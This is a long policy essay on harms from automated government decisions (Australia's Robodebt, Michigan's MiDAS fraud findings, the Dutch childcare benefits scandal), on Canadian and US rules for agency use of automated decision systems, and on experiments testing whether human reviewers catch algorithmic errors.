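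Robodebt, which the government approved in 2015 and moved online in 2016, removed most of this work. Software compared the records, and a letter told the claimant to explain any discrepancy online. If the claimant did not reply, or confirmed the employer's figure, the software spread that figure evenly across the fortnights in the period and calculated a debt from the result. The government planned to process 866,857 discrepancies this way, according to the overview by the Royal Commission (a public inquiry), reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Staff would have needed 43 years to do this at the old pace.

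Australian law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight, so that people got help when they had little or no income. An example with invented, simplified rules shows how averaging went wrong. The full benefit is $500 a fortnight. Claimants can earn $150 a fortnight before the benefit falls, and then lose 50 cents of it for each extra dollar. A worker earns $1,600 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the next 13. She claims only while out of work and receives the full benefit. Her employer reports $20,800 for the year, which the software treats as $800 in every fortnight.

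| While she was on benefit | Actual | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | $0 | $800 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $175 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $2,275 |
| Benefit she received | $6,500 | $6,500 |
| Debt | $0 | $4,225 |

With Robodebt's 10 percent penalty, the agency would demand $4,647.50 from someone who had declared her income correctly and received the right amount.

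Income averaging works if pay is steady, and officials had sometimes used it before robodebt, often with the claimant's agreement. But many claimants do not work standard full-time hours, as Peter Whiteford, an expert for the Royal Commission, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Students are especially exposed to errors because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. In 2014, before the scheme began, the department's own analysis found that just over 95 percent of averaged debts differed from the amount staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

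To correct the figures, claimants needed payslips from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed. The department sent letters to old addresses and left out the compliance team's phone number so that people would respond online. In a 2015 pilot, about 60 percent of people did not respond. By late January 2017 the department had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those who had been through the online system. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so even a claimant with every payslip could struggle to find the mistake.

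### What happened when officials came back

In early 2017, after weeks of bad publicity, the human services minister, Alan Tudge, required a manual step before the department could average anyone's income. From February to August, the department also stopped averaging for people who had received a letter but had not started or finished a review. It then resumed, and over the next three financial years it used averaging in roughly 52 to 66 percent of the debts it calculated.

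Restoring the human step could not make these debts lawful. An official could check that the software had the right employer and had averaged the person's pay correctly, and still approve a debt that the law did not allow. To stop the debt, the official would have had to obtain the person's real fortnightly pay or reject averaging, and rejecting averaging would have meant defying department policy.

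The 2017 changes may have helped some people. About 80 percent of the letters from the second half of 2016 eventually led to a debt, compared with about 52 percent under the revised program. But the department changed several things at once, so the manual step may not have caused the drop.

### Who warned, and who could have stopped it

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015 officials told the social services minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need a change in the law. When the proposal reached Cabinet, it no longer mentioned averaging and said no legislation was necessary. Morrison had the clearest early opportunity to stop the scheme, but the Royal Commission found that he "allowed Cabinet to be misled" by not asking why the legal advice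 had apparently changed within weeks.

Later warnings came from people who saw the scheme's effects. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with her superiors in 2016 and wrote to the department's head, Kathryn Campbell, in January 2017. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, explained the flaw in averaging to Tudge in December 2016. By July 2017 Tudge knew of at least two suicides that relatives attributed partly to the scheme, yet he did not order a review of its basic design.

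On March 8, 2017, Terry Carney, a member of an appeals tribunal, correctly ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt, and told the department to obtain the claimant's actual pay records. The department did not appeal, but it kept averaging other claimants' income. Because the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, those claimants had little chance of learning about the ruling. An appeal to a human reviewer could cancel one debt, but it did not stop the department from issuing thousands more by the same method.

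The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, could have done more, but officials at Social Services first withheld their 2014 legal advice from his office and then gave a false explanation of why it no longer mattered. His April 2017 report accepted that the system's rules met the legal requirements, and ministers cited it for years afterwards. In August 2018 an outside law firm advised Social Services that averaging was not permissible, but officials left the advice in draft.

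Two claimants eventually forced the government to act by suing in the Federal Court. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised the government that averaging alone could not establish a debt, and on November 19 the government announced that it would stop relying on it. In the case brought by one of the claimants, Deanna Amato, the court declared that her averaged tax data could not support a debt.

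### What Australia paid, and whom it punished

The Royal Commission reported that the government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. China Daily (2025) reports that the government had wrongly raised debts against 433,000 people. The scheme was supposed to save $4.77 billion, but it saved about $406 million and cost $971 million to run and wind up, a net loss of $565 million. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide, and was confident that there had been other such deaths.

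The government settled a class action in November 2020, on the day of the trial. Besides the refunds, the deal provided $112 million, which The Conversation describes as interest. After the Royal Commission exposed how much officials had known, the claimants' lawyers appealed against that settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million. The Federal Court approved the new deal on June 23, 2026. The first fixed payments were due from October 2026, but people who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

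In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. It named Campbell and her successor, Renée Leon, but could not punish them because both had left. It recommended reprimands, fines and demotions for four people still in the service, one of whom retired before the penalty applied. The Royal Commission had concluded that Campbell knew the Cabinet proposal was misleading and kept quiet, but the Public Service Commission did not substantiate the allegation that she had misled Cabinet.

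Nobody has faced criminal charges as a result of the Royal Commission's referrals to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). NACC (2026) announced in March that two of the six people referred had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* identifies them as Mark Withnell, who misled Social Services officials while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and Serena Wilson, who misled the Ombudsman. The NACC did not refer them to prosecutors because there was too little admissible evidence, and their key admissions to the investigators could not be used in a criminal trial. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* notes that the NACC made no corruption finding against Morrison, who was also among the six. The agency had taken $11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account without warning, and she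 called the lack of charges "grossly disappointing" in Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026).

The Robodebt inquiries mostly blamed senior people who had real control, so junior staff did not become moral crumple zones. But the findings came years later, when most of the available penalties no longer applied.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

MiDAS, which Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced in October 2013, went beyond Robodebt's claims of overpayment and determined that people had lied. It compared claimants' information with employers' records. When the two disagreed, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account that people had stopped checking once they found work. Claimants had ten days to answer. If they did not respond or chose the wrong answer, the system could issue a finding of fraud without any official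 reading the file.

Michigan law treated fraud as intentional, which was sensible because a claimant and an employer can honestly disagree about why a job ended. A missed message is very weak evidence of intent. The software also had an arithmetic problem similar to Robodebt's. In a 2019 ruling in a separate case, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a federal appeals court described how the software could spread a worker's quarterly income evenly over the weeks, making it look as if the worker had made a false declaration.

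Accused claimants could have to repay the disputed benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount, with interest at 12 percent a year. Someone accused of wrongly receiving $2,000 could therefore owe $10,000 before interest. The agency took tax refunds and part of people's wages, in some cases before they knew about the accusation.

The state's later review covered 62,784 fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. The software made 40,195 of them without human involvement, and 85 percent of those were wrong. A person took some part in the other 22,589, and 44 percent of those were wrong. In all, about 44,000 findings, or 70 percent, were wrong.

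The error rate was thus much lower when staff were involved, though their involvement may not have caused the whole difference, because they may have handled cases with better evidence. Human review was still a poor safeguard, because 44 percent of the fraud findings that reviewers confirmed were wrong. The published figures do not show how long the reviewers had or whether they spoke to the claimants.

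Legal aid lawyers and university clinics noticed the pattern as clients brought them near-identical accusations. Judges overturned many findings, but only for people who appealed in time. The agency's managers could have turned off the automatic findings at any time, but did so only in 2015, after workers had sued in federal court. In a 2017 settlement, the agency agreed to involve a person in every fraud determination, the promise that Crootof and colleagues cite. The agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, was moved to another post, also in 2017, but no official is known to have been prosecuted over the false findings.

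### Bauserman's claim for damages

The refunds did not compensate people for the time they had spent without the money. In 2015 Grant Bauserman and two other claimants sued the agency on behalf of everyone in their position, arguing that it had violated the state constitution by taking their property without a fair process. The agency replied that they had sued too late and that nobody could claim money for such a violation.

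The suit took seven years to get past these objections. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the deadline ran from the day the agency took someone's money, not from the day it accused them. The agency's other argument then went back to the Michigan Court of Appeals (2020), which rejected it. The claimants won again in the Michigan Supreme Court on July 26, 2022, in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

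The court ruled 4–3, holding for the first time that people could win damages for such a violation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). The Institute for Justice's *Michigan* explains that damages are available unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or that branch has already provided an adequate remedy. A Michigan agency that automates accusations now risks paying for the harm as well as returning the money.

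The class could have included up to 40,000 people, according to Michigan Public's *State Supreme Court says victims of jobless benefits system failure can seek* (2022). Three months after the ruling, Michigan agreed to settle for $20 million, or $500 each before legal fees if split equally among 40,000 people.

### The Dutch families whom officials reviewed

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and checked afterwards whether parents had been entitled to it. From 2013 it used a risk model to decide whose claims to examine. The model learned from past applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect, and gave each new application a risk score. Officials manually reviewed the highest-scoring applications.

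According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the official received no information about why the score was high. An official who knew that a change in childcare hours had raised the score could have checked the hours and closed the case. Without a reason, the official had to search the whole file, already knowing that the software had flagged the family as suspicious. The review may have technically avoided Article 22's ban on solely automated decisions, but it was a weak check on the model.

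One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authority had a legitimate reason to check that a foreign parent lived in the country legally, but it could have done so without treating foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Officials had also used nationality when they searched for organised fraud. A model trained on officials' past decisions can reproduce their prejudices and then flag more of the same kinds of families for them to review.

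The model selected only some of the victims. A separate anti-fraud team investigated childminding agencies and stopped payments to large groups of their customers, most of whom had done nothing wrong. People did most of this work, under political pressure after a 2013 scandal about Bulgarian gangs claiming Dutch benefits.

The size of the repayments ruined families, however they had been selected. For example, a family's childcare might cost €11,000 in a year, of which the benefit covered €10,000. If the parents could prove that they had paid only €900 of their €1,000 share, the authority could demand the whole €10,000 back. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros, and officials refused ordinary payment plans to those they classed as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence. Parents lost homes and jobs. More than 2,000 of their children were placed in care, although Statistics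 Netherlands, comparing affected families with similar ones, did not find that the scandal had made this more likely.

Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote in a March 2017 memo that the authority had acted wrongly towards one group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors ignored the memo. The National Ombudsman published a similar conclusion that August. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, was best placed to end the all-or-nothing repayments, but it upheld them until October 2019. It later acknowledged that it had maintained this strict approach for too long.

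The junior finance minister resigned in December 2019 and the whole government resigned in January 2021, though Mark Rutte returned as prime minister after the next election. Also in January 2021, prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The data protection regulator, also a state body, fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

Since late 2020 each recognised victim has been entitled to at least €30,000. About 70,000 parents applied, and by 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 as victims. Many were still waiting to be compensated for losses above that minimum. Palmen, whose warning the authority had ignored, became the junior minister in charge of compensation.

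### Whether automation was to blame

Some experts think the software gets too much of the blame. Nataliya Ilyushina says in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down* that people failed to judge the machine's limits in this case. The Royal Commission put more weight on automation, finding that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm (quoted in CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*).

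Australia's experience partly tests the claim, because officials ran a manual version of Robodebt from July 2015. They too raised debts from averaged tax data when claimants did not reply, so the unlawful rule did not depend on automation. But the online system sent 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files staff had once reviewed in a year. Automation spread the injustice to many more people before the courts could deal with it, and left fewer people like Taylor reading the files.

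In the Netherlands, the law and the courts bear more of the blame. If the tax authority could have reclaimed only the missing €100, a false alarm from the model would usually have led to a request for documents and a small bill. Using nationality to select claimants would still have been discriminatory, but it would not have bankrupted many families.

The claim is weakest for Michigan. The law already required intent, and the software found intent without adequate evidence. Politics still contributed, since the agency cut roughly a third of its staff around the time it introduced MiDAS, and the penalties raised money for the state. But the difference between error rates of 85 and 44 percent suggests that removing people also caused harm.

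These differences affect the remedy. A competent official with time to call the claimant could have prevented many of Michigan's false findings. In Australia, that official could have protected a claimant only by refusing to average their income, and in the Netherlands, could have protected a family only by ignoring a repayment rule that the highest court had approved. When the rule itself is wrong, someone outside the individual case must be able to stop the whole program.

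The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended considering a body that could monitor and audit automated decisions, and called for agencies to make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice After the Robodebt Royal Commission*, thinks later reforms protect individuals better but do little about the more powerful structural causes. His objection is fair, because an auditor cannot remove a minister's reasons for wanting savings. Disclosing the rules would still have made Robodebt harder to defend, because an expert who saw that the software divided a year's pay into equal fortnights could have identified the flaw without seeing any claimant's file.

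## Canadian and US federal rules for automated decisions by agencies

Before a Canadian federal department uses software to decide claims, or to help officials decide them, it must score the system's risks and publish the result. Unless the score is very low, an expert must review the system before launch. The score also determines whether a person must make the final decision.

The US government has a simpler scheme, which separates "high-impact" AI from the rest and does not always require a human decision.

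### What the Canadian directive covers

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect in 2019 and has applied to new systems since April 2020. It covers any technology that "assists or replaces" the judgment of human decision-makers, from simple rules to machine learning. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that this may include AI agents.

The rules cover software that only advises an official, whereas the Pentagon's weapons directive does not cover a program that only recommends targets. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, even a summary of a client's file is covered if an officer uses it to decide eligibility.

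The directive applies to about 97 institutions, but the Canada Revenue Agency is exempt under its founding law. This is a large gap because the agency both collects taxes and pays child benefits, much like the Dutch authority behind the childcare scandal. The directive also excludes the armed forces and national security systems, though the Secretariat asks departments to follow as much of it as security allows.

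Software that only performs calculations or applies plain legal criteria, such as a minimum age, is also exempt, which spares departments a lot of unnecessary paperwork. But a department can misread the law, and Robodebt's averaging would have looked like a simple calculation to anyone who thought it was legal.

### How the answers become a level

A department answers 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* converts the risk answers into a raw score of up to 169 points. The percentage of the maximum score determines the impact level: up to 25 percent is level I, 26 to 50 is level II, 51 to 75 is level III, and above 75 is level IV.

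An agency might use software to read medical records and recommend whether to grant a disability benefit. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists questions on whether the system exercises judgment, how long the effects of a decision last, whether they are reversible, and whether the data include personal information or unstructured text. The scores below are invented, but the maximum scores are real.

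| Risk area | Maximum | Disability benefit example |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 10 |
| System | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 7 |
| Type of decision | 8 | 4 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 52 | 30 |
| Data | 55 | 37 |
| Total | 169 | 96 |

A score of 96 is 57 percent of the maximum, which puts the system at level III. A person must therefore make every final decision.

If the department earns at least 80 percent of the 77 points available for safeguards, the tool deducts 15 percent from the raw score. With 62 safeguard points, the example's score falls from 96 to 81.6, or 48 percent. This puts the system at level II, where the software may refuse claims by itself.

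This deduction can remove the human decision-maker from any system with a raw score between 87 and 99. Some of the safeguards that count toward it, such as a way to challenge decisions, protect wrongly refused claimants, but others, such as consultations and privacy measures, help them much less. A better rule would let safeguards reduce the paperwork but not remove the human decision.

The deduction may not change the impact level. Public Services and Procurement Canada published an assessment that reduced a raw score of 54 to 46. Both scores are at level II on the earlier scale, which had a maximum of 126 according to an older version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's tool.

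Adding up the points also means that a severe effect on people can count for less than a messy project with complicated data. A system with the maximum score for both impact and type of decision would have only 60 points, or 36 percent, if it scored zero in the other areas, though no real system is likely to do so. The EU's AI Act avoids this problem by listing sensitive uses, such as deciding who gets essential benefits.

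The tool also instructs departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. A department that has not studied how long the harm from a wrong refusal lasts could therefore get a lower score than one that has. Requiring the highest-scoring option would give departments a reason to find out.

Still, the scoring method has advantages over a vague standard like "appropriate" human judgment. Anyone can read the questions and published answers, so a critic can point to a particular answer and explain why it is wrong.

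### What each level requires

The requirements below come from the 2023 version of the directive.

| Level | Expected effects | Who decides | Expert review | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, usually brief and reversible | Software may decide alone | None | None |
| II | Moderate, usually short-term and reversible | Software may decide alone | At least one expert | None |
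| III | High, ongoing and hard to reverse | A person makes the final decision | At least one expert | The department's deputy head |
| IV | Very high, often permanent | A person makes the final decision | At least two experts | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

From level II up, departments must tell people that software is involved and give them an explanation if the software contributes to a refusal. Departments must also publish the expert review, or a plain-language summary of it, before launch, as the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains.

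Human decisions are required at levels III and IV because, in administrative law, the fairness owed to a person increases with the significance of the decision. A check before the decision is also more useful than a review afterwards when a mistake is hard to undo. An appeal can return a small fee that software charged by mistake, but it may come too late for someone who lost a home while waiting for a disability benefit.

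The 2023 directive specified little about what the person must do. It required "specific human intervention points" during the process, a final decision by a human, and training, but it set no minimum time per case, so a nominal review could satisfy the wording.

The government amended the directive on June 24, 2025. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft from the previous November, proposed that for decisions at levels III and IV, people review the software's output "for accuracy and appropriateness" and be able to override it. Departments would also have to record overrides, complaints and unexpected effects, and use them to correct problems. These records could reveal offices where reviewers never override the software.

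Primary responsibility for following the directive lies with a senior official, normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the program, rather than with the officer who signs the decision. Under the 2023 text, a breach could lead to any measure the Treasury Board considered appropriate under the Financial Administration Act. The text set no fixed penalty and did not cancel a decision made without the required human involvement.

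### A tool for veterans' disability claims

Veterans Affairs Canada uses a more precise rule than the directive's. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2026) describes a Claim Summary Tool that extracts key details from medical and service records and links them to the original documents. The department says an official may approve a claim based on the summary but must read the entire file before refusing one.

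This puts the slow work where a mistake would hurt the veteran most. If the summary leaves out a helpful doctor's letter, the official can still find it before refusing the claim. The decision letter mentions that AI was used, and the veteran can request a copy of the summary.

The rule has two weak points. An official who has just read an unfavourable summary may look through the file for evidence that confirms it. And if officials treat a partial award as an approval, they could miss evidence that the veteran was entitled to more. The department says it compared decisions made with and without the tool before putting it into use. Repeating that comparison on partial awards would test for the second problem.

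### What published assessments reveal about compliance

Western News (2024) reported in April that departments had published only 18 assessments since 2019. The World Privacy Forum (2024) counted 22 by August, and a Treasury Board official conceded that their quality was uneven.

Those numbers are small compared with the 409 systems in the government's first AI register, released in November 2025, but the ratio is not a compliance rate. Many AI systems make no decisions about anyone, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that 86 percent of the registered systems were for internal use. Some simple automated systems also need an assessment even though they are not AI.

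The Canadian government may not know the compliance rate either. It assembled the register from scattered sources, including access-to-information requests and answers to questions in Parliament, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. To measure compliance, an auditor would first need a complete list of systems that make or influence decisions about people. The register is also a poor guide to human oversight, because Das and colleagues found that it obscures the discretion and training of the staff who use the systems.

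The published assessments show that a benefits system can fall well below the threshold for human decisions. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning tool that helps manage Employment Insurance work rates it at level I. Officers recalculate a claim if the client asks about it, which mostly helps people who already suspect a mistake. Another tool, meant to reduce the program's backlog, may also operate without direct human involvement, but the department must explain any refusal, according to that tool's own *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*.

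### The US memorandum on high-impact AI

The US Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-25-21 on April 3, 2025. The memorandum defines AI as high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Such decisions can concern benefits, jobs and medical care.

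An agency can't avoid the high-impact label just by having a person oversee the system, but it can still argue that the software's output was only a minor factor in the decision. The phrase "principal basis" is about as vague as the European court's test of whether a lender "draws strongly" on a credit score.

For high-impact systems, agencies must:

- test the system before use, and monitor it afterwards
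- assess its likely effects, and have someone in the agency who did not build it review the assessment
- train the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- seek feedback from users and the public

None of these practices requires a person to make the final decision. A US agency could let software refuse a benefit and offer human review to anyone who objects, which Canada would forbid at level III. One advantage of the US rules is that their testing and monitoring duties do not depend on a points total.

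Agencies had one year, until April 3, 2026, to put the practices in place and document them. After that they were supposed to stop using any high-impact system that did not comply, unless it had a waiver or qualified for an exemption, such as the one for limited pilots.

A US agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice by finding in writing that following it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to the budget office, and the agency must publish a summary. These officers must also promote AI within their agencies, so they have a reason to grant waivers freely. In Canada, a department that wants an exception has to ask a government-wide review board, which is safer because the board does not run the program.

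The memorandum does not apply to AI that forms part of a national security system, and the EU's AI Act also excludes national security.

### WISeR and the refusal of treatment

Medicare, the US health insurance program for people over 65 and some disabled people, began testing AI in treatment approvals on January 1, 2026. The pilot, called WISeR, is due to run for six years in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers treatments that the government considers prone to waste or fraud, including skin substitutes, some nerve stimulators and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis.

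Under Medicare's WISeR model, a doctor can ask a private company, which screens requests with AI, to approve a treatment in advance. If the doctor doesn't, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays. Software can help with the screening, but a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse. Like the Canadian veterans' tool, WISeR concentrates human effort on refusals.

The difference is that WISeR's clinicians work for companies that earn a share of the spending they prevent. If the share is 15 percent and a treatment costs $10,000, the company earns $1,500 from a refusal that stops the treatment and nothing from an approval. Clinicians may judge each case honestly, but their employer has a financial reason to give them little time and to set the software to flag more requests.

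Some members of Congress and medical associations have criticized this incentive and warned of delays in care. The House Appropriations Committee voted in September 2025 to block money for the pilot, but it started anyway. The Medicare agency replies that clinicians, not machines, make the refusals, that coverage rules are unchanged, and that it adjusts the companies' pay for the quality of their work. The pay adjustment is the strongest of these points, if refusing a valid request costs a company more than it earns. Having clinicians make the refusals does not answer the objection, because the companies with the incentive to refuse are the ones paying them.

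Appeal figures can make a system like this look more accurate than it is. Under WISeR, a refusal before treatment cannot be formally appealed. The doctor can resubmit the request with more evidence or discuss it with a clinician at the company. To appeal formally, the doctor must provide the treatment, submit a claim and have Medicare deny it, so someone must first risk paying the bill. Few appeals could mean that the refusals were right, or that patients went without treatment.

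Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, shows how many decisions can go unreviewed when review depends on appeals. Its insurers fully or partly refused about 3.2 million requests for prior approval in 2023, according to the health research group KFF. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7 percent of those refusals and won at least a partial reversal in 81.7 percent of the appeals, so appeals changed fewer than one refusal in ten. The other refusals were not necessarily wrong, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

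The Medicare agency could ask independent clinicians to recheck a random sample of WISeR refusals. It could then deduct the cost of wrongful refusals, including those nobody challenged, from the company's pay.

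## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch errors

Agencies rarely publish independent rechecks of their reviewers' decisions, so most of the evidence on human review comes from experiments. Rules that put a person in the loop generally assume that the person will notice and correct a machine's mistakes. The experiments suggest that people do this unreliably and also overturn correct recommendations.

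### When a reviewer adds errors

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer corrects 30 percent of the wrong ones, which leaves 70 errors. The same reviewer wrongly overturns 5 percent of the 900 right ones, which adds 45. The total is 115 errors, 15 more than without the review.

Review reduces the number of errors only if the corrections outnumber the new mistakes. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of right recommendations that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review then helps if:

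*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

If 10 percent of recommendations are wrong, a reviewer fixes more errors than they introduce only if they are more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one. The table shows how this break-even point changes for a reviewer who overturns 5 percent of right recommendations.

| Recommendations that are wrong | Errors the reviewer must correct to break even |
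|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 45% |
| 5% | 95% |
| 1% | Impossible |

Human review becomes harder to justify as software improves. If 1 percent of the software's recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who catches every error but also overturns more than about 1 percent of the correct recommendations will add more errors than they remove.

The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which they seldom are. The reviewer in the example is still worth having if a missed error does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a wrongful overturn. Bombing a school is far worse than sparing a lawful target, so even weak review of strikes may be worthwhile. But overturning the machine can kill people too. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. The ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian and the crew rejected that identification,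 according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

### Recent experiments

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply for food stamps. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the program's rules. For 94 of the caseworkers, a chatbot's suggestion appeared beside each question, and the researchers controlled how often the suggestions were wrong.

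On the 35 questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion, caseworkers without the chatbot got 38 percent right. A right suggestion raised this to 73 percent, and a wrong one cut it to 18.5 percent. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy most on easy questions, from 75 percent to about 30 percent, although there were only four of these.

The caseworkers also rejected good advice. On hard questions, those whose chatbot was always right scored only 65 percent. Caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its real accuracy.

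These caseworkers corrected 18.5 percent of the chatbot's wrong suggestions and changed 27 percent of its right ones to wrong answers. By the break-even formula, their review would have improved on accepting the chatbot's answers only if the chatbot had been wrong more than about 59 percent of the time. However, the researchers had asked them not to look anything up, so they could check the chatbot only against their own memory.

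Review can also fail when people defer very little. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. One group had no AI, a second had an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had an AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned the third group that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

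Participants were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Without AI they had slightly favoured women, but with the discriminatory AI they favoured men. This reversal took only a modest influence on each choice, since participants chose the applicant the AI clearly preferred only about 55 percent of the time.

These professionals had a financial reason to go along with the AI. The experiment paid them according to how well their chosen applicants performed, and most would have earned more by always following it. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own account, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that conclusion for reviewers who get a warning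 but no instruction to act on it.

Soldiers may defer to AI less than the public does. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 civilians of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then saw advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. When the AI was wrong on the easier images, the estimated chance of switching to its answer was 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians.

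The researchers cautiously credit military education. The cadets were also better at the task and took the survey three years later. The analysis adjusts for skill but cannot isolate the effect of training. The paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45 percent of trials. This probably overstates their distrust, because the number of trials suggests that the count includes people whose first answer already matched the AI's and who therefore had nothing to change.

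### What earlier studies found

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. It found that people with a little knowledge of AI were the most prone to automation bias, while those with none tended to distrust AI and those with the most were better calibrated. A short introductory course could therefore make a reviewer more prone to automation bias.

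Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias in public administration and did not find it, as participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction about a teacher's performance than a human expert's. In one study, though, people were more willing to accept a bad prediction when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. A later test on 1,345 civil servants, soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, did not find this pattern, perhaps because the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch police officers followed a mock crime-prediction system when it agreed with their own judgment, which means such reviewers will miss the system's errors when they have made the same ones themselves.

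Doctors have deferred much more. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced.

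Two reviews help explain why people disagree about whether AI assistance works. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Combining them helped where people were better than the AI and hurt where the AI was better. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) updated this work for generative AI and covers 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35.

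An agency can truthfully report that AI improved its staff's decisions even if the software would have done better without them. Only 171 of the 1,955 results compare people using AI with the AI alone, because most experimenters never tested the AI by itself.

### Reviewers who caught mistakes

The best evidence in favour of human review comes from an accident. In 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave workers on its child-welfare hotline a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which calls to investigate. A technical glitch then fed the model wrong data, so some scores were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores the workers should have seen.

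The workers had often noticed that something was wrong. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher and about 30 percent of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been justified, since more than half of the underrated families they investigated in this range later received services, compared with 15 percent of the rest.

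The workers were less successful with false alarms. They needed a supervisor's approval to drop a case in the top risk category. They dropped 34 percent of all such cases and 43 percent of those the glitch had put there by mistake, so most of the false alarms still led to an investigation. Many of the errors in the scores were also small, and the recalculated score is only a prediction. But the study observed trained workers handling real reports of abuse, which a laboratory study cannot do.

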